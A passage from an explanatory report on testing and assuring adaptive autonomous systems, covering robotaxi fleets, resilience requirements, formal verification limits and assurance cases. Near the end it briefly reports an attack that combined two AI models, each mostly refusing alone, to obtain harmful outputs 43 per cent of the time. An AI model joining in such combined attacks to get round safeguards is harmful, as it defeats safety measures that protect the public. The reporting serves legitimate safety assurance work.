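| Driver waits | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 1.9998 |

In 10,000 tests, the driver pulls out about 5,000 times, and the vehicle hits the driver in about 100 of those cases. The estimated collision rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or two per million, which is correct. If drivers pulled out only as often as they do on the road, the tester would need about 50 million junctions to see 100 collisions.

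Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) built on this idea in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*. Most moments of driving contain no danger, and an adversary learns nothing from them, so they removed those moments from its training data and joined the dangerous ones together. The trained traffic drove normally most of the time and adversarially at critical moments. They tested a real automated vehicle on tracks with simulated traffic around it, and reported that the method was between 1,000 and 100,000 times as fast as ordinary testing. A speedup of that size would reduce Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles.

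The correction removes only the bias that the tester introduced on purpose. If real drivers pull out once in 2,000 junctions, five times as often as the tester believes, the true collision rate is ten per million, but the estimate is still two. The error is equally large if the real brakes are worse than the simulated ones, so that the real vehicle hits one driver in 10 instead of one in 50. More runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct either error.

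Interaction makes p(x) harder to know. The tester needs the rate at which drivers pull out in front of this vehicle, and recordings of ordinary traffic don't contain it. The rate may also change after release, as drivers adapt to the vehicle.

A single unexpected failure can also change the estimate greatly. Suppose one of the 10,000 tests ends in a collision with a driver who was waiting, a situation that the tester thought safe. That failure has a weight of almost 2 and raises the estimate from two per million to about 202. The tester cannot tell from one event whether the earlier estimate was far too low or the new one is far too high. Finding out would take more tests of ordinary traffic, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

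### Partners chosen to be difficult

Testing a system against an adversary is a poor way to learn how it will work with a cooperative partner that has different habits. Google DeepMind's *Melting Pot*, which Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests this kind of interaction in more than 80 scenarios. Developers train a group of agents in a simulated world, where the agents might have to share a resource or divide up work. The tester then mixes some of these agents with others they never met in training, and scores only the developers' agents.

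In some scenarios, the agents under test are the majority and have to deal with a few newcomers. In others, they are the newcomers and have to fit in with established habits. An agent that does well in one role may do badly in the other.

These held-out partners are programs, so a high score doesn't show that an agent will work well with people. The partners also lose their value if developers train agents with them, which is hard to prevent once the partners are public. Dizdarević and colleagues kept their simulated Hanabi players on a private server for this reason.

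An average score can also hide a partner's rare but important behaviour. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott and colleagues (2021) borrowed the idea of unit tests from software engineering, where each one checks a small piece of a program. They put an agent into a chosen situation in Overcooked and checked whether it acted sensibly. Some tests started the game from an unusual state, and others gave the agent an unusual partner. For example, a tester might keep the partner still in a narrow passage and check that the agent finds another way to deliver the soup.

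Tests of specific situations, used to compare three proposals for making agents more robust, revealed differences that average scores generally did not. A failed test also gives the developer more information than a low average, because it identifies the situation that the agent mishandled. But the tests cover only the situations that their writers thought of, and the pass rate gives little information about how often those situations arise.

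A teammate may also break down. In *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), Phan and colleagues replaced some agents in a simulated factory team with antagonists that learned to make the team fail, while the other agents learned to keep working despite them. The trained antagonists could then be used to test teams that had never encountered them.

Suppose a dispatcher has ten route agents. A tester could replace one, then two, then three of them with antagonists, and measure the share of on-time deliveries each time. If the share drops from 95 to 90 per cent with one antagonist and to 30 per cent with two, the team can tolerate one faulty agent but not two. A broken agent may do less harm than an antagonist, since its failures aren't timed to do the most harm. But it may also do something the antagonist never learned, so the test doesn't show the true worst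 case.

### Tests that change with the system

A fixed set of tests becomes less informative as a system adapts to it. In *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems* (2018), Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues conclude that an adaptive system needs an equally adaptive test. They propose *scenario coevolution*, in which the system gets better at handling test scenarios while a search makes them harder.

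Gabor, Sedlmeier and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario Co-Evolution for Reinforcement Learning on a Grid World Smart Factory Domain*, tried this in a small simulated factory. An agent had to take five items to the right workstations on a 7 × 8 grid without running into four obstacles. The positions of the obstacles were the only thing the tests could change, but even that gave almost ten million settings, including some that were impossible. The procedure repeated a cycle:

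1. The agent trained on the current set of obstacle layouts.
2. The best version of the agent so far tried each layout, and a lower score marked the layout as harder.
3. An evolutionary search kept the hardest layouts, altered and combined them, and added a few random ones.
4. After several rounds of search, the agent trained on the new layouts.

The search excluded layouts that made the task impossible, such as one that completely blocked a workstation. Without this check, it would have selected impossible layouts because the agent always fails on them, and the agent would have learned nothing from them.

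Agents trained this way did better than conventionally trained ones, including on random layouts. The evolved layouts also challenged agents more than random tests did, even agents trained by another method. Gabor and colleagues call the improvement on easy cases the "exam effect", because a student who can solve hard problems can usually solve easy ones. This effect is plausible on a small grid with one kind of obstacle, but less certain on the road, where a vehicle that learns to expect reckless drivers might become so cautious that it blocks ordinary traffic.

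Gabor and colleagues recommend keeping earlier scenarios to prevent the agent from losing old abilities. They define a new set of scenarios as at least as hard as an old set if, for every scenario in the old set, the new set contains one that demands at least as much. *The Scenario Coevolution Paradigm* (2020), an extended account of the idea, also includes human developers, who can add to the system as the tests evolve.

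However, scenarios used to develop a system are poor evidence of how it will handle new ones. Gabor and colleagues therefore advise that final test data overlap as little as possible with the data used in coevolution. They admit that this duplicates a lot of work and that independent data are usually scarce. The arms race in Go supports their caution, since the final defender still lost most of its games against a new attacker.

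Current versions replace parts of the procedure with language models. In *COvolve* (2026), language models write both the agents' policies and the environments that challenge them, and the two sides compete in a zero-sum game. The evaluation includes standard environments that this process did not produce. For driving, the policies were trained in one simulated town and tested in another with sharper turns, narrower lanes and more pedestrian crossings. This is a better check than testing on evolved environments alone, but both towns share the same simulator's errors in modelling how cars and people move.

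### Guarantees about whole runs

The rule of three failed for the learning junction rule because each test changed the system. The rule of three becomes valid again if each test is an entire run, from a fixed starting state through all the adaptation that follows, and the runs are independent. *Testing Self-Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics* (Mandrioli and Maggio, 2021) uses this approach.

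One of their examples is a simulated service that monitors people with chronic illnesses. It sends requests to outside providers, which sometimes fail, and shifts requests towards those that have been reliable. In each run, the researchers randomised the number and type of requests and the providers' availability and reliability. They recorded the average number of attempts a request needed.

They ran the service 500 times, and the worst average was 2.081 attempts. To see what this supports, imagine the level that exactly 2 per cent of all possible runs would exceed. The chance that 500 random runs all stay below that level is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If even one run exceeds it, the worst result in the sample lies above the level, and at most 2 per cent of future runs can be worse. The tester can therefore say, with 99.996 per cent confidence, that at least 98 per cent of runs will need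 no more than 2.081 attempts on average. In general,

(1 − ε)ⁿ = β,

where ε is the share of runs that may be worse, n is the number of tests, and β is the chance that the claim is wrong. This is the equation behind the rule of three, with β in place of 0.05.

The result doesn't depend on how the software adapts or how the scores are distributed. Mandrioli and Maggio compare it with extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the worst results and extends it to rarer ones. The estimated chance of needing more than 1.9 attempts was 0.92 per cent when they fitted the curve to the 100 worst results and 0.37 per cent when they used the 25 worst. They couldn't tell from the theory which estimate was better.

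Some runs can be worse than the bound. From test 117 to test 225, the worst average so far was 1.848. After test 225, the tester could have been almost 99 per cent confident that at least 98 per cent of runs would be no worse. Test 226 then produced 2.081. This was consistent with the statistical claim, which allowed up to 2 per cent of runs to be worse by any amount.

Averaging within a run can hide failures too. If a thousand requests needed 1.5 attempts on average, one of them may still have needed a hundred, and that one may have been urgent, such as a request for an ambulance. A tester who needs to detect such delays should record the longest delay in each run instead of the average.

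The test inputs must also resemble those the system will receive in use. Mandrioli and Maggio advise testers to randomise whatever will vary in use and is unknown beforehand, and to keep the rest fixed. Even then, the guarantee covers only runs of the length tested. If a vehicle learns for a year and each simulated run lasts a week, the 500 results contain no data on the remaining 51 weeks.

### Breaking a live service on purpose

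Some failures appear only when a complete service is running under real load with all its connections. *Chaos engineering* is a way to find them by causing small faults in a system while people are using it. Engineers choose a measure of normal service, predict that it will stay steady, and then introduce a fault such as a lost server or a slow connection. They compare the affected part of the service with an unaffected part, and stop the experiment if it starts to harm customers.

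Netflix made the practice well known with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. In September 2014, Amazon had to restart many of the servers it rented to other companies. Netflix reported that 218 of its more than 2,700 database servers restarted and 22 of those did not come back online. Its automatic repair system replaced those 22, and the service had no downtime that weekend.

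This was a realistic trial because Amazon, not Netflix, chose the timing. But it lasted only one weekend and tested the kind of fault that Netflix had been practising for, so it provides little evidence about a fault that corrupts data on every server at once.

A robotaxi company could use the same approach to study the queue that formed during the San Francisco power cut. Engineers might delay the answers to a few cars' requests for remote help and watch whether the cars clear the junction anyway. But the delays that matter most appear only when many cars request help at once, and an experiment small enough to be safe may never produce them. Engineers could not responsibly black out a city's traffic lights, so they would have to simulate an outage of that size.

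### Could proof replace testing?

All of these methods sample a system's behaviour, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every possible run. Could engineers skip testing and prove that a system meets its specification?

In *The Insufficiency of Formal Design Methods*, Edmonds and Bryson show that no general procedure can do this. Their argument starts from Alan Turing's result on the halting problem, which is that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

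If we number all programs and all inputs, then for any n we can define an n-by-n table with a 1 where the program stops on the input and a 0 where it doesn't. Each table is finite, so a simple program could store it. A specification can define the correct table precisely even if nobody knows what it contains.

Now suppose that somebody had a universal checker, which could take any program and any specification and always tell whether they match. Then anyone could solve the halting problem:

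1. Take a program and an input, and let m be the larger of their two numbers.
2. Write out every possible m × m table of zeros and ones. For m = 3, there are 2⁹ = 512 of them.
3. Run the checker on each one until it finds the table that meets the specification.
4. Look up the program and the input in that table.

Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem in general, so a universal checker cannot exist. The argument applies to any specification language that can express basic arithmetic.

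Edmonds and Bryson then show that even very simple groups of agents run into this limit. The agents in their example do not learn or reason. Each holds some tokens, receives one more at every step, and follows one of a fixed set of plans. In each plan, the agent gives tokens to other agents and then checks whether a particular agent has none left. The result determines its next plan.

Even so, such a group can carry out any computation. The number of tokens each agent holds can represent a number in a computer's memory. An agent adds one to its number by keeping its new token, leaves the number unchanged by giving one token away, and subtracts one by giving two away. With the check for zero, these operations are enough to imitate any program, so no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary group of these agents will ever reach a given plan.

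This theorem rules out a method that works for every system, but engineers need to check only the one they have built. In 2009, for example, researchers proved that the C code of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, meets its specification. The theorem applies to single programs as much as to groups of them. It also gives no reason to prefer testing, since no set of tests could check every system either.

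The imitation also requires agents that can hold any number of tokens, which no real computer allows. If three agents can each hold at most nine tokens, there are only 1,000 combinations of holdings, and a computer can check each one with every combination of plans. If ten agents can each hold up to 999 tokens, there are 10³⁰ combinations of holdings alone. The problem is still solvable in principle, but there are far too many states to list.

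Edmonds and Bryson also make the more practical objection that a proof connects a program to its specification, but people adapt to a system once it is in use. Fraud-detection software, for example, changes the kinds of fraud people attempt. Designers could keep a group of agents small and predictable enough to analyse, but this may remove the adaptability that made it useful. Edmonds and Bryson recommend publishing reusable code with testable claims about its behaviour, along with the conditions and number of runs in which each claim has held.

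### What proof about bounded models offers

Proof is still very useful when engineers can describe the important part of a system as a small model. In *model checking*, a computer searches every state the model can reach for one that violates a stated property.

Suppose the signals fail at a junction of four roads, and every vehicle gives way to traffic from its right. If each road is empty, has a vehicle waiting or has a vehicle crossing, the model has at most 3⁴ = 81 states. A model checker would quickly find the state in which four vehicles wait for each other forever. Engineers could then add a rule that the vehicle from the north goes first in that case, and run the check again.

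If they also checked whether every waiting vehicle eventually crosses, they would find that a steady stream of vehicles from the right can keep one vehicle waiting indefinitely, even though the traffic never locks up. A random simulation might run for a long time without producing such a stream, but the model checker considers every order in which vehicles can arrive.

The result holds for the model. If every driver in the model gives way to the right, the proof doesn't cover drivers who fail to. Engineers can add such drivers, but they still have to decide what those drivers might do.

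Nobody can list the reachable states of a large neural network in this way. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes severe problems of scale and specification in verifying large models directly. Even a successful proof about a model would help only if engineers could connect it to a requirement for the whole vehicle. The paper is a research agenda, so it gives reasons for its approach but no experiment that shows the complete approach working.

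Zheng and colleagues propose building systems with a part small enough to make proof manageable. A neural network would turn camera images into an explicit description of the scene, with objects, positions and degrees of uncertainty. Conventional software would use that description to make decisions, and engineers would try to prove properties of this software. They would test the neural network and add a runtime monitor to step in when its assumptions fail.

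An assume-guarantee contract would connect the parts. It might require the network to report "unknown" when fog hides a pedestrian crossing, and the planner to slow down whenever it receives that report. Engineers may be able to prove that the planner always slows down, but they would still need tests to find out how often the network reports an empty crossing when somebody is on it.

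## What should robustness and resilience requirements say?

A contract can require a planner to slow down whenever the cameras return "unknown". Engineers still have to decide how much fog the vehicle must handle, and how much the service may degrade in thicker fog. *Robustness* means maintaining the required behaviour under a stated range of disturbances. *Resilience* means limiting the loss and recovering when a disturbance exceeds what the designers planned for.

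Suppose traffic signals lose power in a city with a robotaxi fleet. If one signal is dark, vehicles treat it as a four-way stop, and passengers notice nothing. If 20 are dark, more vehicles request remote help, but the operators keep up and service stays normal. A fleet that always manages this is robust to 20 dark signals. If 300 are dark, normal service is impossible. A resilient fleet then carries fewer passengers, keeps the junctions clear, and resumes normal service soon after power returns, while a brittle fleet blocks the streets until people come to move the cars.

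In the notation W, S ⊨ R, a robustness requirement weakens the environment assumptions, W, for example from "every signal works" to "no more than 20 signals are dark". A resilience requirement sets a weaker R for when even the weakened assumption is false.

### Competing definitions

Engineers use "robustness" and "resilience" in conflicting ways. *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future* (Woods, 2015) sorts the uses of "resilience" into four senses. This table shows how each sense might apply to the fleet, using tests with invented limits.

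| Sense of "resilience" | Meaning | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound | Returning to normal after a shock | Service is back to 95 per cent of normal two hours after the power returns |
| Robustness | Absorbing disturbances | Service stays normal with any 20 signals dark |
| Graceful extensibility | Stretching when a surprise pushes the system past its limits | Vehicles still clear the junctions when no operator answers, whatever the reason |
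| Sustained adaptability | Staying able to adapt to future surprises as conditions change | The fleet passes the other three tests again after each new city, vehicle type and software version |

Jean-Claude Laprie, a French computer scientist, defined resilience in 2008 as "persistence of dependability when facing changes". In Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, a dependable system delivers service that people can justifiably trust and does not fail unacceptably often or severely. The changes may be foreseen or unforeseen, and may take seconds or years. A tester can apply this definition by repeating dependability tests after each change. *How Resilient is your computer system?* proposes measures of whether a system's protective mechanisms are still appropriate after a change.

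The same event can show a lack of resilience under one of these definitions but not another. When Waymo's August 2025 software release sent cars past school buses, the fleet did not stay dependable through a change the company had planned, so it lacked resilience in Laprie's sense. Graceful extensibility poorly describes what the fleet lacked, because no outside surprise had pushed it past its limits.

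Requiring rebound can also lead to a different design than requiring robustness. Strigini (2012), in *Fault tolerance and resilience*, imagines two computers in a place with strong electromagnetic noise. Computer A has heavy shielding, so the noise hardly affects it. Computer B often fails but always recovers in time to keep the service correct. Only B rebounds, but A is just as dependable, and A is the better choice if B sometimes fails permanently. B's recovery mechanisms might still help with other problems that shielding cannot stop. Choosing between them requires estimating how likely each kind of disturbance is, and definitions of rebound and robustness do not provide that estimate.

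Even "robust" has incompatible meanings. In 2022 slides for the FAA, the American aviation regulator, Woods limits robustness to "well-modeled disruptions". Laprie quotes a 1985 book that calls a system robust if it can still deliver service in conditions "beyond its normal domain of operation", which is close to Woods's graceful extensibility. A buyer who orders a "robust and resilient" vehicle may therefore get something different from what they intended. Naming the disturbances and putting numbers on the permitted losses is safer.

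### Limits that a test can check

A robustness requirement needs a declared set of disturbances, D:

for every disturbance d in D, the requirement R holds.

The simplest D is a count, such as "any 20 of the city's 1,000 signals". Strigini notes that engineers can often read such a limit directly from a design, such as the number of faulty parts a computer can tolerate. They would have to test the fleet, however, and there are about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 signals from 1,000. Twenty dark signals along one main road may be much worse than 20 scattered across the city, so testers should search for bad patterns as well as sample at random.

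Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini (2023), in *A Framework to Measure the Robustness of Programs in the Unpredictable Environment*, use a drone in a gust of wind to distinguish two properties. The drone's program is *reliable* if the gust barely moves the drone off its path, and *adaptable* if the drone returns to its path within a set time, however far the gust pushed it. Because the wind and the program may both behave randomly, the framework compares the probabilities of different outcomes with and without the disturbance, not just two individual flights.

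Adaptability limits how long a departure lasts but not how large it is. A drone could be back on its path in ten seconds and have hit a building on the way. A resilience requirement therefore needs at least a limit on depth and a limit on time. If N(t) is normal service, Q(t) is actual service, and the system recovers at time T, then

depth of loss = the largest value of N(t) − Q(t),

time to recover = T, and

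total loss = ∫₀ᵀ (N(t) − Q(t)) dt.

Total loss combines depth and time into a single measure, so very different failures can have the same total. Suppose one fleet falls 60 percentage points below normal service and recovers at a steady rate over 6 hours, while another falls 30 points and recovers steadily over 12 hours. Each loss is the area of a triangle, so both total 180 point-hours (½ × 60 × 6 and ½ × 30 × 12). If a hospital needs the fleet to run at no less than half of normal service, the first fleet falls short for an hour and the second never does. If full service must be back within eight hours, before the morning rush, only the first fleet meets the requirement.

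Limiting the depth of a drop and the recovery time is also not enough without limiting the total loss. A fleet that falls 60 points, stays there, and recovers just before the six hours are up loses almost 360 point-hours, about twice as much as one that recovers steadily over the same period. Availability targets have a similar weakness, because they limit total outage time but not the length of each outage. Laprie equates 99.9 per cent availability with 8 hours and 46 minutes of outage a year, which could be one long, serious outage or 526 one-minute outages that few people notice.

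The result also depends on how service is measured. If the measure is passenger trips, a car parked at the depot and a car blocking an ambulance both score zero, so the requirement needs a separate limit on blocked junctions. N(t) should vary with the time of day so that normal quiet periods at night are not counted as failures.

All these limits describe a single disturbance. For a long-run failure rate, Strigini uses the *coverage factor*, c, the probability that the system tolerates a disturbance when one occurs. If disturbances are rare and occur f times a year, the system fails about

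(1 − c) × f

times a year. With 40 power cuts a year and c = 0.95, the fleet fails twice. The company cannot reduce the number of power cuts, but it can halve the failures by raising c to 0.975.

The value of c depends on the mix of disturbances. Suppose the fleet tolerates 99 per cent of cuts that affect one signal and 50 per cent of cuts that affect a whole district. If one cut in ten is district-wide, c is about 0.94. If half are, c is about 0.75. A requirement should set c separately for each type of disturbance, because a good average may come entirely from easy cases.

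### Stating what may give way

Most written requirements specify what a system "shall" do, with no exceptions. *RELAX*, by Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues, presents a requirements language for systems that adapt as they run. Engineers use it to state which requirements may be relaxed and how.

One of their examples is an office system that must keep the same business contacts on all of Alice's devices at all times. If a device loses its connection, this becomes impossible. Engineers could write an alternative for each problem they can think of, but then the system could use only those alternatives. In RELAX, engineers can instead require that as many devices as possible have the same data at all times, and that eventually all of them do. The system may use any method that achieves this.

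The procedure has four steps.

1. Decide whether the requirement must always hold. If so, leave it alone as an *invariant*.
2. Otherwise, write down which facts about the surroundings matter (ENV), what the system can observe (MON), how the observations reveal the facts (REL), and which other requirements are affected (DEP).
3. Decide whether those facts are uncertain enough to make the requirement hard to meet. If they are not, treat it as an invariant too.
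4. If they are, add a phrase such as "as many as possible", "as early as possible" or "eventually".

Whittle and colleagues apply this to a smart home for Mary, a 65-year-old with high blood pressure. Her fridge has to read as many food packages as possible instead of every one, which leaves more capacity for emergencies. The DEP entry records that this makes her diet plan less reliable.

Relaxed requirements are difficult to test. If the system must "eventually" ensure that Mary drinks enough, no finite test can show that it has failed, because she might drink tomorrow. "As early as possible" has a formal meaning in *fuzzy logic*, where a statement can be partly true. For example, exactly 2 might count as "roughly 2" to degree 1, 1.75 to degree 0.5, and anything below 1.5 to degree 0. For "as early as possible", the degree is highest for an immediate response and falls with delay but never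 reaches zero, so even a very late response slightly satisfies the requirement. A tester also needs a hard limit, such as "as early as possible, and always within two hours".

### A fleet requirement for dark signals

All the numbers in this example are invented. During a power cut, a fleet of 800 vehicles is on the road, and each vehicle reaches 10 dark junctions an hour. At some of them, the vehicle asks for remote help, and each request takes an operator one minute. The average number of busy operators is

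800 × 10 × (request rate) × 1/60.

If vehicles request help at 5 per cent of dark junctions, they occupy about 7 operators. That rises to about 67 if they request help at 50 per cent, perhaps because the junctions are crowded and other drivers are confused.

Seven operators would have almost no slack. If requests arrive at random and the time to answer them varies randomly around one minute, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 2.6 minutes with seven operators and about 3 seconds with 10.

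Suppose the company has 20 operators on duty. They can answer 1,200 requests an hour, enough for 15 per cent of the 8,000 crossings. At a 50 per cent request rate, each moving vehicle sends five requests an hour, so the operators can keep only 240 vehicles moving. At any moment, another 20 vehicles are getting help and the other 540 are waiting, for about 27 minutes each time.

Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, calls this *saturation*, meaning that current demands have used up the capacity to respond to anything new. He recommends comparing the remaining capacity with what current and upcoming demands will require. With 20 operators, the fleet has 13 to spare at a 5 per cent request rate and none at 15 per cent, so a manager can see the spare capacity shrinking while every vehicle is still getting a prompt answer.

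The company could employ 67 operators around the clock, but most would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Requiring the fleet to need less help would probably be cheaper.

| Subject | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | A vehicle never waits for help inside a junction. After 30 seconds without an answer, it crosses if it can do so safely, and otherwise pulls over | Cut the connection at every stage of a simulated crossing |
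| Shared points of failure | No single loss, such as the operators' office or a phone network, stops more than 10 per cent of vehicles | Remove each one in turn from a simulation of the whole fleet |
| Saturation | Once 16 of the 20 operators are busy, vehicles that block traffic get help first, and no more vehicles enter the dark district | Raise the request rate from 5 to 50 per cent |
| Recovery | In a one-hour power cut, service falls by no more than 60 points, returns to normal within 6 hours and loses no more than 180 point-hours | Simulate the cut, the return of power and the passengers who then all want a ride |

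Woods describes three ways in which adaptive systems break down, and each supports part of this table. First, a system may respond too slowly to keep up with a growing problem, which is why the saturation rule takes effect before all the operators are busy. Second, the parts of a system may work at cross-purposes, as vehicles do when they compete for the same operators, so somebody has to set priorities for the whole fleet. Third, people may keep using an approach that no longer suits the conditions. A fleet of 80 vehicles could ask for help at half of all dark junctions and occupy only 7 operators, but 800 vehicles asking at the same rate would occupy 67. Waymo's checks had likewise worked well before the San Francisco power cut.

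In RELAX, the ban on waiting inside a junction and the limit on collisions would be invariants. The required number of vehicles in service could be "as many as possible, and never below 40 per cent of normal". The extent of the power cut is the important fact about the surroundings. No single vehicle can see this, but if several vehicles report dark signals in neighbouring streets, that is good evidence of a district-wide cut. Under DEP, the engineers would note that fewer requests for help mean more crossings without a second opinion, so they would have to show that vehicles which cross unaided still meet the collision limit.

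### Margins, diversity and graceful degradation

A safety margin is often the cheapest protection. For example, increasing the number of operators from seven to ten reduces the average wait from 2.6 minutes to 3 seconds, although the operators are then idle for a third of their time.

A margin helps only if the disturbance is a larger version of one that the designers expected. Ono and colleagues criticise spacecraft requirements that make a design "just enough" for an environment nobody has seen. When the OSIRIS-REx spacecraft reached the asteroid Bennu, the surface was much rockier than expected. The team judged the planned laser-based navigation too risky for touchdown and switched to an experimental method that used camera images. A second laser of the same kind would presumably not have solved the problem.

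Ariane 5's backup failed for the same reason as its main unit, which is a strong argument for making backups different from each other. *Evolutionary Mechanics* (Whitacre, Rohlfshagen and colleagues, 2011) borrows a form of diversity from biology called *degeneracy*, in which each part can do several jobs, some of which other parts can also do. In simulations of planning a vehicle fleet, degeneracy made fleets much more robust to unpredicted changes without reducing efficiency. It also made central decisions harder because there were more ways to assign the work, but local decisions still gave nearly optimal results. The evidence comes only from simulations, and real organisations would also have to pay for training and maintenance.

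A robotaxi company could apply the idea by training its customer-service staff to answer vehicles' requests. Whitacre and colleagues explain that such overlap works partly because different jobs are busiest at different times. In a power cut, however, stranded passengers would be phoning customer service while the vehicles also needed help, so fewer of the trained staff would be free to answer the vehicles.

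Diverse software can protect less than expected for a similar reason. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, both fail on one in a million. But some inputs are hard for any team to handle correctly. If one program fails on a tenth of the inputs on which the other fails, both fail on one in 10,000, a hundred times as often. The company pays two teams to write and maintain the programs in either case.

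*Graceful degradation* means losing service gradually as conditions get worse. Strigini observes that engineers often require it but have no standard way to measure it. One proposal is to plot the remaining service against the number of parts lost. With invented figures:

| Operators unavailable | Service in fleet A | Service in fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 95% | 100% |
| 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 75% | 60% | 10% |

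Fleet B is more robust, since it can lose half its operators without affecting passengers. Fleet A degrades more gracefully. A requirement that mentions only full service would favour B, so the company should set a minimum level of service at several points along the curve. Each degraded mode also costs money to build and test. Because vehicles rarely use these modes, faults in them can stay hidden until an emergency.

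### Can anyone verify a response to the unforeseen?

Strigini points out that engineers can predict how often a familiar hardware fault will occur, and that even when they don't know how frequent faults are, they can often work out which ones a design will tolerate. But some surprises violate the assumptions behind the analysis. Designers can try to allow for these surprises but cannot tell how well they have succeeded.

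Engineers can write requirements about consequences, whatever the cause. Operators might stop answering because of a power cut, a severed cable, a strike or something nobody has imagined. In each case the vehicle gets no reply, and a tester can reproduce that by disconnecting it. This test covers unforeseen causes as long as the lost contact is their only effect. An earthquake that cuts the connection may also crack the road, and then the vehicle's response to losing contact is only part of what matters.

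Claims that a system can handle conditions outside its specification need a close look. In *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026) simulated a ship that had to avoid other vessels in conditions outside its operational design domain. Their method updates a model of how one situation leads to another, identifies the situations most likely to lead to a violation of the requirements, and changes the controller to avoid them, in this case by making an emergency stop. A fixed controller violated the requirements in all 20 variants of the test, and the adaptive one avoided violations in 14.

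That is a real improvement, but one requirement was only that the probability of a near-collision within the next 50 situations stay below 95 per cent, which a ship could meet with a 5.8 per cent risk in every situation. The disturbances were also random changes to the probabilities in a model whose situations the researchers had already listed, so the results are evidence more about known situations occurring at unexpected frequencies than about unknown situations. Vázquez and colleagues call the results preliminary.

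### When protection creates new weaknesses

A more troubling objection is that protecting a system from some disturbances can make it more fragile to others. In the 1970s, engineers began to run the same computation on several computers so that the healthy ones could outvote a faulty one. Three computers seemed to be enough until researchers found that a faulty one could send different messages to the others. Suppose computer B reads a sensor as "stop" and computer C reads it as "proceed". If the faulty computer, A, tells B "stop" and C "proceed", each healthy computer sees a two-to-one majority for its own reading, so they act differently. Strigini reports that tolerating one faulty computer could therefore take four computers instead of three.

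In his other example, a ship with a more stable hull rights itself faster after it tilts, but it also rolls faster with the waves, which makes it harder for the crew to work.

The fleet's new requirements could have side effects too. If vehicles cross dark junctions after 30 seconds of silence, someone who jams the phone network can make them all cross without a check. If the company suspends service when it suspects a power cut, one false alarm that stops the whole fleet for two hours loses 200 point-hours, more than the requirement allows for a genuine one-hour cut.

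Engineers can often estimate whether the trade-off is worthwhile. Suppose a new protection raises the fleet's coverage of district-wide power cuts from 0.5 to 0.9. It also adds complexity and causes false alarms, which lower the fleet's coverage of single dark signals from 0.99 to 0.97. The city has 40 power cuts a year.

| Share of cuts that are district-wide | Failures a year without the protection | Failures a year with it |
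|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.36 | 1.48 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.60 | 1.23 |

The protection reduces failures by over a third in a city with many large power cuts and doubles them in a city with few. If a failure during a district-wide cut does far more harm than one at a single junction, the company might reasonably want the protection in both cities.

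## How can confidence be kept up after release?

The decision to release the fleet depends on many estimates, including the share of power cuts that affect a whole district. The company will learn the true share only once the fleet is in use, and that share may change when the city rebuilds its grid. Engineers therefore need a way to record such estimates and to notice when one stops being true.

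### The argument between evidence and claim

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that links evidence to a claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use. For the vehicle at the junction, a small part of one might read:

- Claim: in the mapped city, the vehicle hits crossing traffic at no more than one junction in 100,000.
- Evidence: in 300,000 simulated crossings, it hit nobody.
- Argument: the simulated drivers behave like the city's drivers, the simulated brakes work like the real ones, and the company will release the version it tested.

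Suppose that a year later, drivers have learned that the vehicle always brakes for them, and they now pull out into gaps of two seconds instead of five. The argument from the simulation results to the claim no longer holds, even though the results are still accurate and people still care about the claim.

Richard and colleagues also trace the trouble with AI agents to the argument that connects evidence to claims. A company that makes claims without evidence has no basis for confidence, and if it collects evidence without making claims, its data don't inform any decision. Both gaps are fairly easy to see. A failed argument is harder to notice because the file still looks complete, and the test reports in it can satisfy every procedural requirement.

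Changes to the system can also invalidate the argument. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker used two AI models that each complied with less than 3 per cent of harmful requests when attacked alone. The attacker got unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining them. Sound evidence about each model therefore didn't show that the pair would be safe.

### Narrower claims that expire

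Richard and colleagues find no support in the public record for a claim as broad as "the agent plans routes safely". They think engineers could defend four narrower kinds of claim if the methods behind them mature. Where uncertainty remains, they propose stating the conditions under which the evidence expires and naming an owner for that uncertainty. The following example, with invented details, shows how this might look for the route-planning agent.

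| Kind of claim | Claim about the route agent | Expires when | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded task | It plans only detours, for up to 50 vehicles, in the mapped city | The company adds a district or a 51st vehicle | Head of operations |
| Correct trajectories | It reads a current road notice before at least 99 per cent of detours | Six months pass, or the model changes | Test lead |
| Enforced rules | It cannot edit the map of closures without a dispatcher's approval | Somebody connects a new tool | Software lead |
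| Known variation | On repeated runs of the same jobs, 90 to 96 per cent of arrivals are on time | Two weekly reruns in succession fall outside that range | Fleet manager |

Each claim is modest enough to check. For the second, a tester could draw 300 recorded runs at random and look for a detour without a current notice. If there are none, the rule of three supports the claim with 95 per cent confidence. A language model could read the records more quickly, but Richard and colleagues report that a model's verdicts can change when the scoring instructions are reworded with the same meaning. They consider such models better suited to sorting records for human attention than to certifying a system.

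The expiry conditions in the table are guesses, and better ones will be hard to find. One of the main unsolved problems, according to Richard and colleagues, is how large a change in behaviour should trigger a retest, a return to the old version or withdrawal. Many of the methods they recommend come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command, the setting they studied.

### A monitor for fog

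The vehicle can check some of the assumptions in its assurance case as it drives. A *runtime monitor* is a separate mechanism that checks stated conditions while the system is in use and triggers a response when one fails. In fog, for example, a monitor could check that the vehicle can always stop within the range of its sensors.

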